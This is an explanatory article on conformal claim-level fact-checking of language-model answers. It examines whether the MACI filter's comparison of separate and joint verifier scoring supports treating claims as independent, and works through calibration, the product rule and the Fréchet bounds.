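# Scoring claims separately or together when a language model checks facts, and what the comparison says about claim dependence

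## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write answers of several sentences in which most statements are true and a few are false. Claim-level fact-checking methods try to find the false ones. A program splits the answer into claims, short statements that can each be true or false on their own. A second language model, the verifier, then estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a claim filter removes the doubtful ones. Much of this work is meant for fields such as medicine and law, where a reader may act on one wrong sentence.

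Anyone building a filter has to decide whether to give the verifier one claim at a time or the whole list. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, while testing a filter they call MACI. The results were similar, and they took this as support for treating the claims in an answer as independent of one another. Judging that inference requires knowing what the verifier receives and returns, and how the filter uses the numbers.

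### One answer, from text to scores

One example in the MACI paper uses the question "What's the difference between arthritis and reactive arthritis?" The model's answer describes arthritis as a general term for inflammation of the joints and reactive arthritis as a condition that follows an infection elsewhere in the body. It then lists symptoms and ends with the claim that the condition is typically temporary.

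The question belongs to MedLFQA, a collection of health questions that each come with a long reference answer. Noh and colleagues took the model answers, claims and labels from Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, who had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the questions and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. The arthritis answer yields about twenty claims, with the sentences about symptoms split into one claim per symptom. There is no strict rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a claim as "an atomic proposition" and deliberately leave the boundary to whatever splitter is in use. Claims can also overlap. For example, three of the arthritis claims are that the condition resolves on its own, that it does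 so once the underlying infection is treated, and that the infection needs treatment for the condition to resolve.

To set up and test a filter, researchers also need a true-or-false label for each claim. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo decide whether the reference answer supported each claim. In the arthritis answer, the model labelled two claims false, the ones naming joint stiffness and fatigue as symptoms. "False" here means only that the model found no support in the reference answer, and language models wrote some of the reference answers. To keep the verdicts consistent, the labelling prompt also included the earlier claims from the same answer with their verdicts, so the model did not label the claims within an answer independently.

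The verifier works without labels or reference answers. Noh and colleagues instruct it to act as an expert fact-checker, check the claim against its general knowledge, write out its reasoning and then give a factuality score from 0 to 1, the probability that the claim is true. Debated or partly supported claims should get 0.4 to 0.6, and only demonstrably false claims should get 0. Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) score the claim this way, and MACI takes a weighted average of their scores.

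The table below lists eight of the arthritis claims with their real labels. The scores are invented for the worked example that follows.

| Claim | Label | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis describes inflammation of the joints | true | 0.98 |
| Reactive arthritis is a reaction to an infection elsewhere in the body | true | 0.97 |
| Its symptoms include joint swelling | true | 0.93 |
| Its symptoms include joint stiffness | false | 0.90 |
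| Its symptoms include eye inflammation | true | 0.88 |
| Its symptoms include fever | true | 0.74 |
| Its symptoms include fatigue | false | 0.70 |
| It is typically temporary | true | 0.62 |

The simplest filter keeps every claim whose score is at or above a threshold. A language model can then merge the remaining claims into readable prose.

### Separate and joint scoring

In separate scoring, the verifier receives the question $P$ and one claim, and returns one score. An answer with $N$ claims takes $N$ calls:

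$$(P, c_i) \mapsto s_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

In joint scoring, the verifier receives the question and every claim of the answer in a single call, and returns a list:

$$(P, \{c_1, \dots, c_N\}) \mapsto (s_1, \dots, s_N).$$

Both procedures produce one score per claim, and the downstream filter can use either set of scores in the same way. Each score from joint scoring still applies to a single claim, unlike a joint probability, which is the chance that several things are all true. If a joint call returns 0.9 for each of two claims, and both scores are exactly right, the chance that both claims are true could still be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. The procedures differ in the information behind each score. When the verifier rates "joint stiffness" in a joint call, its input also includes the wording of the claims about swelling and fever, but no verdicts on them.

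Both procedures also differ from asking for a single verdict on the whole answer. By the labels above, that verdict would be "false" for the arthritis answer, and a filter could not use it to remove the claims about stiffness and fatigue while keeping the rest.

One practical difference between separate and joint scoring is the number of model calls. The MedLFQA sample in the MACI paper has 2,000 answers and 33,833 claims, about 17 per answer. With three verifiers, scoring every claim separately takes more than 100,000 calls, while scoring each answer's claims together takes 6,000.

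Joint scoring was common before anyone compared it with separate scoring. Cherian and colleagues obtain one of their scores from a prompt that contains the original question and the full list of claims and requests a probability for each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), who introduced this kind of filter in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split the answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score in the same call. The prompt therefore included the whole answer, but it did not include the question. A verifier can also combine the two methods by receiving the full list but scoring one claim per call. The sample prompt on the conference poster by Noh and colleagues has this form, although their paper describes separate scoring as the main setting.

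### How calibration sets the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of filtered answers will be free of errors, because verifiers can be overconfident and an answer with twenty claims has twenty chances to contain an error. Conformal calibration addresses this by using labelled answers to set the threshold so that a chosen share of new answers, say 80%, will contain no false claims after filtering.

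The procedure starts with a set of labelled answers whose claims the verifier has scored. It then finds each answer's lowest safe threshold, the lowest cut-off that, like every higher one, removes all the false claims. With a simple threshold filter, this threshold depends only on the highest-scored false claim. In the arthritis answer, that is the claim about joint stiffness, which scored 0.90, so the lowest safe threshold is just above 0.90, or 0.91 if scores come in hundredths. An answer without false claims gets a threshold of 0.

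Suppose that ten other labelled answers give these values, sorted from low to high:

0.00, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.79, 0.86, 0.94

Write $\alpha$ for the share of answers in which an error is tolerable and $n$ for the number of labelled answers. The calibrated threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 80%, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 8.8 rounded up, which is 9. The threshold is therefore 0.86.

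If the arthritis answer is treated as new, with its labels hidden from the filter, a threshold of 0.86 keeps the top five claims in the table. These include joint stiffness, so this answer is one of the failures that the 80% target allows. At a 90% target, $k$ is 9.9 rounded up, the threshold rises to 0.94, and the filter keeps only the top two claims, both of which are true. At a 95% target, $k$ would be 11, but there are only ten values, so the only safe option is to remove every claim. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled answers.

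Mohri and Hashimoto proved that this procedure achieves at least the target rate if the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable. This roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. If no two answers share the same lowest safe threshold, the rate also exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the procedure then deletes more text.

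The guarantee also holds only on average across all answers, not for a particular answer or topic, and it can fail if the questions change after calibration. The average is also taken over possible sets of labelled answers, which matters when the set is small. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset by hand and repeatedly split them into halves for calibration and testing. The average rate tracked the target closely, but the rates for single splits varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

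### Coverage and retention

Two numbers describe how a filter performs. Coverage is the share of answers whose kept claims are all true, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success. Retention is the average share of an answer's claims that the filter keeps, whether true or false.

A filter that deletes every claim has perfect coverage and zero retention, while one that deletes nothing has full retention and the same coverage as the original answers. Between these extremes, an answer can pass or fail at the same level of retention. With a threshold of 0.72, the filter keeps six of the eight arthritis claims, for a retention of 75%, but the answer fails because one of the six, joint stiffness, is false. A filter with access to the labels would also have a retention of 75%, but it would keep the six true claims and the answer would pass. It is therefore hard to tell from retention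 alone whether a filter removed the right claims, or from coverage alone what is left to read.

Calibration keeps coverage near the target, so filters differ mostly in retention. Noh and colleagues compared three filters on MedLFQA with a coverage target of 80%. A single-threshold filter based on Mohri and Hashimoto's method had 80% coverage and 6% retention, the filter of Cherian and colleagues had 81% and 56%, and MACI had 80% and 71%.

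### The single-threshold filter and its successors

In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto applied conformal calibration, an older statistical technique, to filtering claims. Their filter uses one threshold for all answers. Apart from an idealised score that used the labels, their best-performing score came from sampling five alternative answers to the same question and having GPT-4 count how many supported each claim, rather than from asking for a probability. This assumes that claims a model makes up vary more from answer to answer than facts it has learned. Before filtering, only about a quarter of the short biographies written by GPT-4 were free of errors. The filter raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

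That is far better than the 6% above, or the 2% retention that Noh and colleagues report for the single-threshold filter on biographies at the same target. The two biography tests differ in much more than the filter. In the later one, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and a language model supplied the labels instead of human annotators. Retention figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are between filters run on the same answers with the same labels.

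Using one threshold for every answer also makes the filter less reliable for some groups. Cherian and colleagues found that, on 8,516 biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, the coverage of the global filter varied with the popularity of the page, so the guarantee held on average but failed for some groups of people. They replaced the fixed threshold with one that depends on features of the question and answer. For the medical questions, these features include the length of both texts, the source of the question, and the mean and spread of the claim scores. They fit a regression that predicts the quantile of the lowest safe thresholds from the features, instead of using one quantile for every answer.

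They also let the target probability of correctness vary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, it gave a four-sentence answer, and the global filter had to remove nearly all of it to reach 90%. Their method kept almost the entire text by lowering the stated probability to 63%. Across the medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the stated probabilities then ranged from 50% to 85%. Noh and colleagues object that keeping more text isn't worth the weaker assurance where errors are dangerous.

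In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues calibrated one global threshold on answers about inventions and landmarks together. The threshold was too strict for the inventions and too lax for the landmarks. Rescaling the scores according to the question brought both groups closer to the target.

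MACI sets a separate threshold for each group of questions and also changes what the threshold applies to. It sorts the claims from highest score to lowest, multiplies the scores in that order, and stops at about the point where the running product falls below the threshold. Noh and colleagues motivate this rule with an idealised case in which the labels of an answer's claims are independent.

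## What it can mean to call claims independent

Noh and colleagues use the word "independent" in more than one way. They split answers into "independent atomic claims", their verifiers score each claim "independently", and in their idealised case the labels are statistically independent. Only the last concerns how likely the claims are to be true together. They also concede that real claims "may exhibit correlations, redundancy, or logical dependencies", which are also different things.

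Two claims can be connected in four ways that matter here. They can be logically related, the wording of one can give information about the other, their labels can depend on each other, and the verifier's errors on them can be correlated. As before, $P$ is the question and $c_i$ is a claim. $C$ is the text of all the claims in the answer, and $Y_i$ is the label of $c_i$, 1 for true and 0 for false.

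### Logical relations

Claim A entails claim B if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. Two claims repeat each other if each entails the other, and they contradict each other if they cannot both be true. In the arthritis answer, the claim that reactive arthritis occurs as a reaction to an infection in the gastrointestinal tract entails that it occurs as a reaction to an infection in another part of the body. The answer's claims that the condition is "a type of arthritis" and "a form of arthritis" repeat each other.

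*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) calls a set of statements independent when none follows from the rest and none merely repeats another. It treats correlations from shared instruments or data as a separate matter. By this definition, two readings from the same faulty thermometer count as independent, even though if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

Logical relations limit which scores make sense. If A entails B, then

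$$p(A) \le p(B),$$

because B is true in every situation that makes A true, and possibly in others. Claims that repeat each other must have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of two contradictory claims cannot add up to more than 1. If a verifier gives 0.90 to an infection in the gastrointestinal tract and 0.80 to an infection in another part of the body, at least one score is wrong, and anyone can see this without the labels.

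The inequality must hold only when both probabilities are based on the same information. This is true in a joint call, but in separate scoring the input changes from claim to claim, and a claim's wording can be evidence about its writer. Suppose a model gives exact birth dates only when it knows them. An exact date is then more trustworthy than a bare year, so a perfectly rational verifier that sees each claim alone could score the date higher, even though the date entails the year. MACI's verifiers are instructed to check claims against general knowledge, so this exception should matter little for them.

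Current models break the inequality fairly often. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models for the probabilities of linked statements about 160 items, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. "The label is X" entails "the label is not Y", so it should never get a higher probability than the second statement. Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14.5%. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1.

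Those answers came from separate requests. When Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item into one request, Jev's answers changed by about 0.012 on average, no more than between two runs of the same request. The probabilities of a statement and its negation had a sum as far from 1 as before. So, at least for Jev, asking related questions together did not make the answers more coherent. Jev's architecture is not public, though, and a language model that writes out its reasoning about a list of claims might behave differently.

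Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, given the answer to the first. A correct answer to the whole question requires a correct second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. It was lower on 31% of questions when they measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. It was lower on only 4.9% when the model stated its confidence as a number, but mainly because nearly all the stated numbers were extreme. Scores that hardly vary can meet this condition even if the model doesn't grasp the logic.

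### Informative text

The wording of the other claims is informative if it changes the right probability for this one:

$$\Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, C) \neq \Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, c_i).$$

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example from a biography of Dick Hanley, in which Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. A checker that takes the claims one at a time finds support for both. But next to the year of birth, the claim about the death reads as a claim about the swimmer, who did not die in 1970. The two claims don't contradict each other, since a man can be born in 1936 and die in 1970.

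The right score for a claim on its own is an average of the right scores in context, taken over the answers in which the claim might appear:

$$\Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, c_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, C) \,\big|\, P, c_i\big].$$

Suppose half of the answers that say Hanley died in 1970 are otherwise about the football figure and half are about the swimmer. The claim should score 0.5 when judged alone, but 1 or 0 when judged with the rest of the answer, depending on which Hanley the answer describes. Informative context can therefore change individual scores a great deal without changing their average.

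How much text a verifier should get depends partly on the task. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, score each claim from its text alone, without even the question, because they want to check claims from any source, including people. In reasoning tasks, the definition of a correct claim may refer to other claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues count a step in a mathematical solution as correct only if it follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. They call the usual alternative, in which each claim is true or false by itself, "independent factuality", and think it may suit recall tasks such as writing biographies. But checking claims in isolation also fails on the Hanley text, which is a biography.

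### Label dependence

Two labels are dependent if learning one of them changes the probability of the other, even for someone who already knows the question and the wording of every claim:

$$\Pr(Y_j = 1 \mid P, C, Y_i = 0) \neq \Pr(Y_j = 1 \mid P, C).$$

An answer might cite a clinical trial and claim that it enrolled 400 patients and lasted two years. The reader can't tell whether the model invented the trial. Neither claim entails the other, but if the enrolment figure turns out to be false, it becomes more likely that the model invented the trial, which makes the claim about duration less credible.

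Logical relations between claims nearly always produce label dependence. If A entails B, the probability that both are true is $p(A)$. Independence would require it to be $p(A)\,p(B)$, which equals $p(A)$ only if $p(A)$ is 0 or $p(B)$ is 1. The trial example shows that label dependence can also arise without a logical relation.

Label dependence is relative to what someone knows. A reader who knew all the facts would give every claim a probability of 0 or 1, so one label could reveal nothing about another. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how likely it is that an AI agent has completed its task, states explicitly that its probabilities depend on the information available to the estimator. Noh and colleagues instead describe questions, claims and labels as random draws from a distribution. Taken literally, this leaves little randomness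 once the question and the claims are fixed, except in the labelling. In MedLFQA, even the randomness in the labelling may not be independent from claim to claim, because the labelling model saw its earlier verdicts.

There is some evidence that false claims tend to follow one another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that claims in long answers by Qwen3 models were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio was 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest in this comparison, which has 8 billion parameters. It stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti used only answers with both supported and unsupported claims to limit the influence of hard topics.

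This is good evidence that labels within an answer are related, but weaker evidence for label dependence as defined above, because the comparison does not hold the wording fixed. A competent verifier might recognise from the text that a whole passage is invented and give every claim in it a low score. Learning one claim's label might then add very little information about the others.

### Dependent verifier errors

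A verifier makes an error when its verdict disagrees with the label, for instance when it gives a false claim a score above 0.5. Write $e_i = 1$ for an error on claim $i$. Errors are positively dependent if, across many answers, the verifier gets two claims from the same answer wrong together more often than the separate error rates imply:

$$\Pr(e_i = 1, e_j = 1) > \Pr(e_i = 1)\,\Pr(e_j = 1).$$

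The two arthritis claims labelled false, about joint stiffness and fatigue, are both plausible, so a verifier that relies on general knowledge may well rate both highly. A single mismatch between general knowledge and the reference answer then causes two errors.

Whether a verifier's errors are independent can greatly change how often it gets two claims in the same answer wrong. If it is wrong on 10% of claims and its errors are independent, it gets both claims of a given pair wrong in 1% of answers. If it instead gets every claim wrong in one answer out of ten and every claim right in the rest, it gets both wrong in 10% of answers.

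*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures this kind of clustering with the intraclass correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (\bar{k} - 1)\,MS_W},$$

where $MS_B$ and $MS_W$ describe how much the errors vary between groups and within them, and $\bar{k}$ is an adjusted average group size. The value is near 0 when errors do not cluster and 1 when the verifier is either right or wrong about each group as a whole. In that paper a group consists of several answers to one prompt, as in the training method GRPO, but the formula would work just as well for the claims of one answer.

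*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) studies a task closer to claim-level checking. A language model read 180 answers and judged which of a set of prepared claims each answer contained. It got 4.72% of these verdicts wrong and leaned towards accepting claims, and its errors clustered by question. Judging whether an answer contains a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true, so the error rate itself is a poor guide to how accurately a model checks facts.

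Different models can also be wrong on the same items, which matters for a filter such as MACI that averages three models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding verifiers that fail on the same items does little to correct those errors.

### Why self-contained claims can still be dependent

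Many systems try to produce claims that a checker can assess without the rest of the answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes one procedure for doing this. A language model splits each sentence into single propositions, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, and makes implied relations of time, cause and comparison explicit. It then adds context such as presuppositions and checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. The resulting claims are "independent" in that a checker can assess each one alone, but the procedure doesn't make their labels statistically independent.

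Rewriting a claim to be self-contained can make the text of the other claims less useful for checking it. If "he died in 1970" becomes "the swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970", a verifier has enough information to reject the claim without reading the others. But rewriting can also copy an uncertain assumption into several claims. In the trial example, both self-contained claims would name the trial, and both would be false if it did not exist.

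King and colleagues face the same problem when they split the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims, such as that a coding agent fixed the reported bug and that it introduced no new defects. These two claims differ in content, and a checker could test them separately, but one careless edit could leave the old bug in place and create a new one. King and colleagues look for overlap between claims as a warning sign, and note that a lack of overlap does not establish independence.

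### Four test cases

The table applies the definition of label dependence to four pairs of claims. The probabilities are invented examples of what a reader might assign after seeing the wording of both claims.

| Pair | First true | Second true | Both true | Both true if independent | Second true if first is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
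| "Born in 1950" and "aged 30 in 1980" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Two claims about a possibly misidentified person | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Two unrelated facts from one answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

A paraphrase of a claim gives the reader no new information, so the right score for the original stays the same, even though the two claims always have the same label. A model's actual scores for the two wordings may still differ. Matta and colleagues found that confidence based on sampled answers changed by 0.16 on average between two wordings of the same question.

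If "aged 30 in 1980" means at some point in the year, the claim that someone was born in 1950 entails the claim about age. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone born in 1949 was also 30 until their birthday in 1980. The reader in the table gives 1950 a probability of 0.5 and 1949 a probability of 0.2, so the claim about age has a probability of 0.7, which satisfies the inequality for entailed claims.

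In the third row, the question concerns one of two people with the same name, and the answer describes one of them. The reader gives a 70% chance that it is the right one. Both claims are true of the person described and false of the namesake, so either both are right or both are wrong, even though they have no logical relation. In Hanley's biography, the text reveals the mix-up to anyone who knows the two men, but here it leaves the identity open, and the reader's uncertainty makes the labels dependent.

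Even claims about two unrelated facts, such as the height of a mountain and the founding year of a university, are slightly dependent. Suppose a reader thinks the model that wrote the answer is equally likely to get 95% or 65% of such facts right. If the first claim turns out to be false, the 65% rate becomes more likely, and the probability that the second claim is true drops from 0.80 to 0.69. A reader who knew the model's accuracy would have no reason to make this adjustment.

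### The two premises in the MACI assumption

Noh and colleagues define the ideal score of a claim as $p^*(P, c_i) = \Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, c_i)$, which depends only on the question and that claim. To justify multiplying scores, they then assume that, given the question and all the claims, the labels are independent and each claim is true with probability $p^*(P, c_i)$. This combines two premises. The text premise is that the wording of the other claims adds nothing:

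$$\Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, C) = \Pr(Y_i = 1 \mid P, c_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The label premise is that no label dependence remains once the wording is known:

$$\Pr(Y_1 = y_1, \dots, Y_N = y_N \mid P, C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(Y_i = y_i \mid P, C).$$

Either premise can fail while the other holds. A reader who knows both Hanleys can label every claim with certainty after reading the whole biography, so the label premise holds trivially, but the text premise fails. A reader who judges the two claims about age from their own knowledge of the person learns nothing from seeing them together, so the text premise holds, but the label premise fails because the labels are strongly dependent. Both premises concern true labels and ideal scores, so neither covers dependence among a verifier's errors.

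Joint scoring can provide evidence only about the text premise, because it returns no probability for any combination of claims. For the claims about age, a perfect verifier would return 0.50 and 0.70 whether it scored them separately or together, even though their labels are dependent. The notation in the MACI paper can obscure this limit. Noh and colleagues write the joint scores as $p(c_i \mid C)$, which looks like the probability of a claim given that the others are true, but $C$ stands only for their text.

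To learn about label dependence from a verifier, one would have to ask it a different question, such as how likely the second claim is to be true if the first is true. King and colleagues describe an estimator built from such questions but did not adopt it, because the queries would be more complex and estimation errors could make the result depend on the order of the claims.

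## The product rule and where it needs independence

A single-threshold filter keeps or removes each claim based on its own score, regardless of how many other claims the answer contains. Noh and colleagues instead apply the threshold to the probability that all the kept claims are true. They compute this probability by multiplying the kept claims' scores, which is correct when the claims are independent.

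### How the filter chooses claims

The filter sorts an answer's claims from the highest score to the lowest. If $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score, the running product after $k$ claims is

$$\Pi_k = p_{(1)} \, p_{(2)} \cdots p_{(k)}, \qquad \Pi_0 = 1.$$

For a threshold $\tau$, the filter keeps the top $K$ claims, where $K$ is the largest $k$ with $\Pi_k \ge \tau$. If the top claim scores below $\tau$, the filter keeps no claims.

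The conference poster by Noh and colleagues has an example with five claims and a threshold of 0.90:

| Score | Running product | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.931 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.372 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | no |

The poster stops there, but the paper adds a random step. Keeping three claims is a little safer than the threshold demands, and keeping four is much too risky. The filter therefore keeps the fourth claim occasionally, with probability

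$$\gamma = \frac{\Pi_K - \tau}{\Pi_K - \Pi_{K+1}} = \frac{0.931 - 0.90}{0.931 - 0.372} \approx 0.055.$$

Averaged over the random draws, the chance that all kept claims are true is then exactly 0.90. But this also means that about one time in eighteen, the filtered answer includes a claim that is more likely false than true.

A single threshold of 0.90 would keep the same three claims. The two filters differ more on long answers. If an answer has twenty claims that each score 0.95, the single threshold keeps all of them, but the product rule keeps only two, because the running product falls from 0.903 after two claims to 0.857 after three.

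Calibration works as before, except that each answer's lowest safe threshold, which Noh and colleagues call the conformity score, now applies to the running product. In the arthritis answer, the highest-scoring false claim, joint stiffness, ranks fourth. With the invented scores used earlier, the running product is 0.884 after three claims and 0.796 after four. The lowest safe threshold lies between these two values, and exactly where depends on the random draw.

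With a single-threshold filter, that value depended only on the score for joint stiffness. Noh and colleagues argue that relying on one score makes calibration too sensitive to the verifier's error on that claim. Their value also depends on the scores of the three claims ranked above that claim. In slides for a talk, they overstate this by saying that the value uses the "relationship of claims". The product depends on how many other claims there are and how high they score, but it counts a claim and its paraphrase as two separate risks.

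### Where independence enters

If the scores are the ideal ones, $p^*(P, c_i)$, independence turns the running product into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{the top } k \text{ claims are all true} \mid P, C) = \Pi_k.$$

Multiplying the probabilities requires both premises above. The label premise allows the multiplication, and the text premise makes $p^*(P, c_i)$ the right number to multiply. The talk slides describe an ideal verifier that returns each claim's probability given the question and the whole set of claims. Under that definition, the text premise is unnecessary, but the label premise is still needed.

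Noh and colleagues call the assumption idealised and write that it is "used only to obtain a tractable benchmark" for how much text a filter could keep. Two of their results depend on it.

One is Lemma 2, which states that with ideal scores the lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose the highest-scoring false claim is in place $k$. The lowest safe threshold is then a random point between $\Pi_k$ and $\Pi_{k-1}$. Under independence, the chance that the first $k-1$ claims are true and the next one is false is

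$$\Pi_{k-1}\,(1 - p_{(k)}) = \Pi_{k-1} - \Pi_k,$$

which is exactly the length of that interval. Every interval gets a probability equal to its length, so the values spread evenly. A coverage target of 90% then leads to a threshold of about 0.90, and calibration has nothing to correct. The wording of the lemma mentions only ideal scores. Independence enters through a line in the proof, according to which the filter has coverage of exactly $\tau$ "by construction".

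When claims are dependent, these lengths no longer match the probabilities. The two claims about a possibly misidentified person each have a probability of 0.70, and they are either both true or both false. Their running products are 0.70 and 0.49. If the claims were independent, there would be a 21% chance that the first-ranked claim is true and the other false, but here that never happens. With a threshold of 0.60, the filter drops the lower-ranked claim about half the time, even though keeping it would add no risk.

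Even with independence, Lemma 2 needs a special convention for answers without false claims. Three independent claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 of being true are all true 83.8% of the time before any filtering. Removing claims can't lower that rate, so no filter can reduce coverage to exactly 80%. Noh and colleagues set the running product after the last claim to 0, as if every answer ended with an imaginary false claim. The lemma holds if keeping the imaginary claim counts as an error. Otherwise, the lowest safe threshold is 0 for every fully true answer, and the thresholds across all answers are spread evenly only above $\Pi_N$, the product of all the scores.

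The other result is that, under independence, the filter keeps as many claims as possible. No set of $k$ claims has a higher product than the $k$ highest-scoring claims, so no set larger than the filter's choice is entirely true with probability $\tau$ or more. With dependence, a larger set may reach $\tau$, as the pair about the misidentified person shows when $\tau$ is 0.60.

Noh and colleagues also state that the version with the random step maximises expected retention, but this is false even when claims are independent. With twenty claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, and a threshold of 0.80, their filter keeps four or five claims, 4.4 on average. Another filter, though not one anybody would want to use, could keep the whole answer 31% of the time and delete it otherwise. Because an empty answer counts as a success, this filter also has 80% coverage, and it keeps 6.2 claims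 on average, more than the supposed maximum.

### Why coverage holds without independence

Theorem 1 in the MACI paper guarantees that average coverage reaches the target, and Theorem 2 guarantees the same within each group of questions that has its own threshold. Neither theorem covers how the claims in an answer relate to each other. The proofs require that the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable, and that a stricter threshold never restores a claim that a looser one removed.

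Calibration compares whole answers with one another. Each answer contributes one number, its lowest safe threshold, however many claims it has. The new answer's number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the calibrated threshold no more often than the target rate. This holds even if the labels within an answer depend on one another or the scores are badly wrong.

The printed algorithm doesn't quite match the proof. The proof uses the rounding rule given earlier, which picks the ninth of ten values for an 80% target. The printed algorithm picks the smallest value that at least 80% of the labelled answers do not exceed, which is the eighth. This lowers the guaranteed rate from 82% to 73%. With 500 labelled answers, the printed algorithm still guarantees 79.8%, so the mismatch hardly matters in the experiments, which set aside 1,500 answers per dataset for calibration.

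Losing exchangeability does much more damage. Noh and colleagues tested this by putting more of the factual MedLFQA answers into the calibration set and more of the error-prone ones into the test set. Coverage fell below the 80% target in all three risk groups. They then resampled the calibration answers to resemble the test answers, using features such as text length that require no labels. Coverage rose from 68% to 76% in the low-risk group and from 65% to 84% in the medium-risk group, but slipped from 77% to 75% in the high-risk group.

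### The bound on lost retention

Real verifiers don't return ideal scores, and Theorem 3 is meant to show how much retention this costs. Let $V$ be the average squared difference between the verifier's scores and the ideal ones. Assume also that few claims have an ideal score close to the threshold: the share within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\tau$ is at most a constant times $\epsilon^\beta$. The theorem then bounds the difference in retention between the real and the ideal scores by

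$$\Delta \le \mathfrak{C}' \, V^{\beta/(\beta+2)},$$

where $\mathfrak{C}'$ is another constant. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, cutting the squared error to an eighth halves the bound. If $\beta$ is 0, the bound does not shrink at all.

The proof, however, covers a simpler filter, which keeps a claim whenever its own score is at least $\tau$. Noh and colleagues say they chose this simplification over the full product rule. With the simpler filter, the real and ideal scores lead to different decisions on a claim only if its ideal score is near the threshold or its real score is far from the ideal one. With the product rule, the decisions can also differ because errors on higher-ranked claims add up.

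Suppose twenty claims have ideal scores of 0.95 and a verifier gives each of them 0.93. A simple threshold of 0.80 keeps all twenty with either set of scores. The product rule with the same threshold keeps four claims with the ideal scores and three with the verifier's, so a small error in the scores removes a quarter of the kept claims. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, but in practice each set of scores gets its own calibrated threshold.

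Better scores probably help MACI. In the experiments, retention rose as the weighted average of three models reduced the squared error. But Theorem 3 doesn't establish how fast retention should improve under the product rule, with or without independence.

### How far the product can be from the truth

Without any assumption about dependence, the separate probabilities still limit the joint one. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

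$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all } k \text{ claims true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

The upper bound holds because the claims can't all be true more often than the least likely one is. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. It equals that sum if no two claims are ever false together.

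| Claims | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.838 | 0.90 |
| Twenty, each at 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

For the three claims, the product is at most 0.062 too low or 0.008 too high. For the twenty claims, the product alone gives almost no information about the probability that all are true. Suppose each claim is false in five of a hundred such answers. If each answer contains exactly one error, no answer is entirely true, but if all the errors fall in the same five answers, the other 95 are entirely true.

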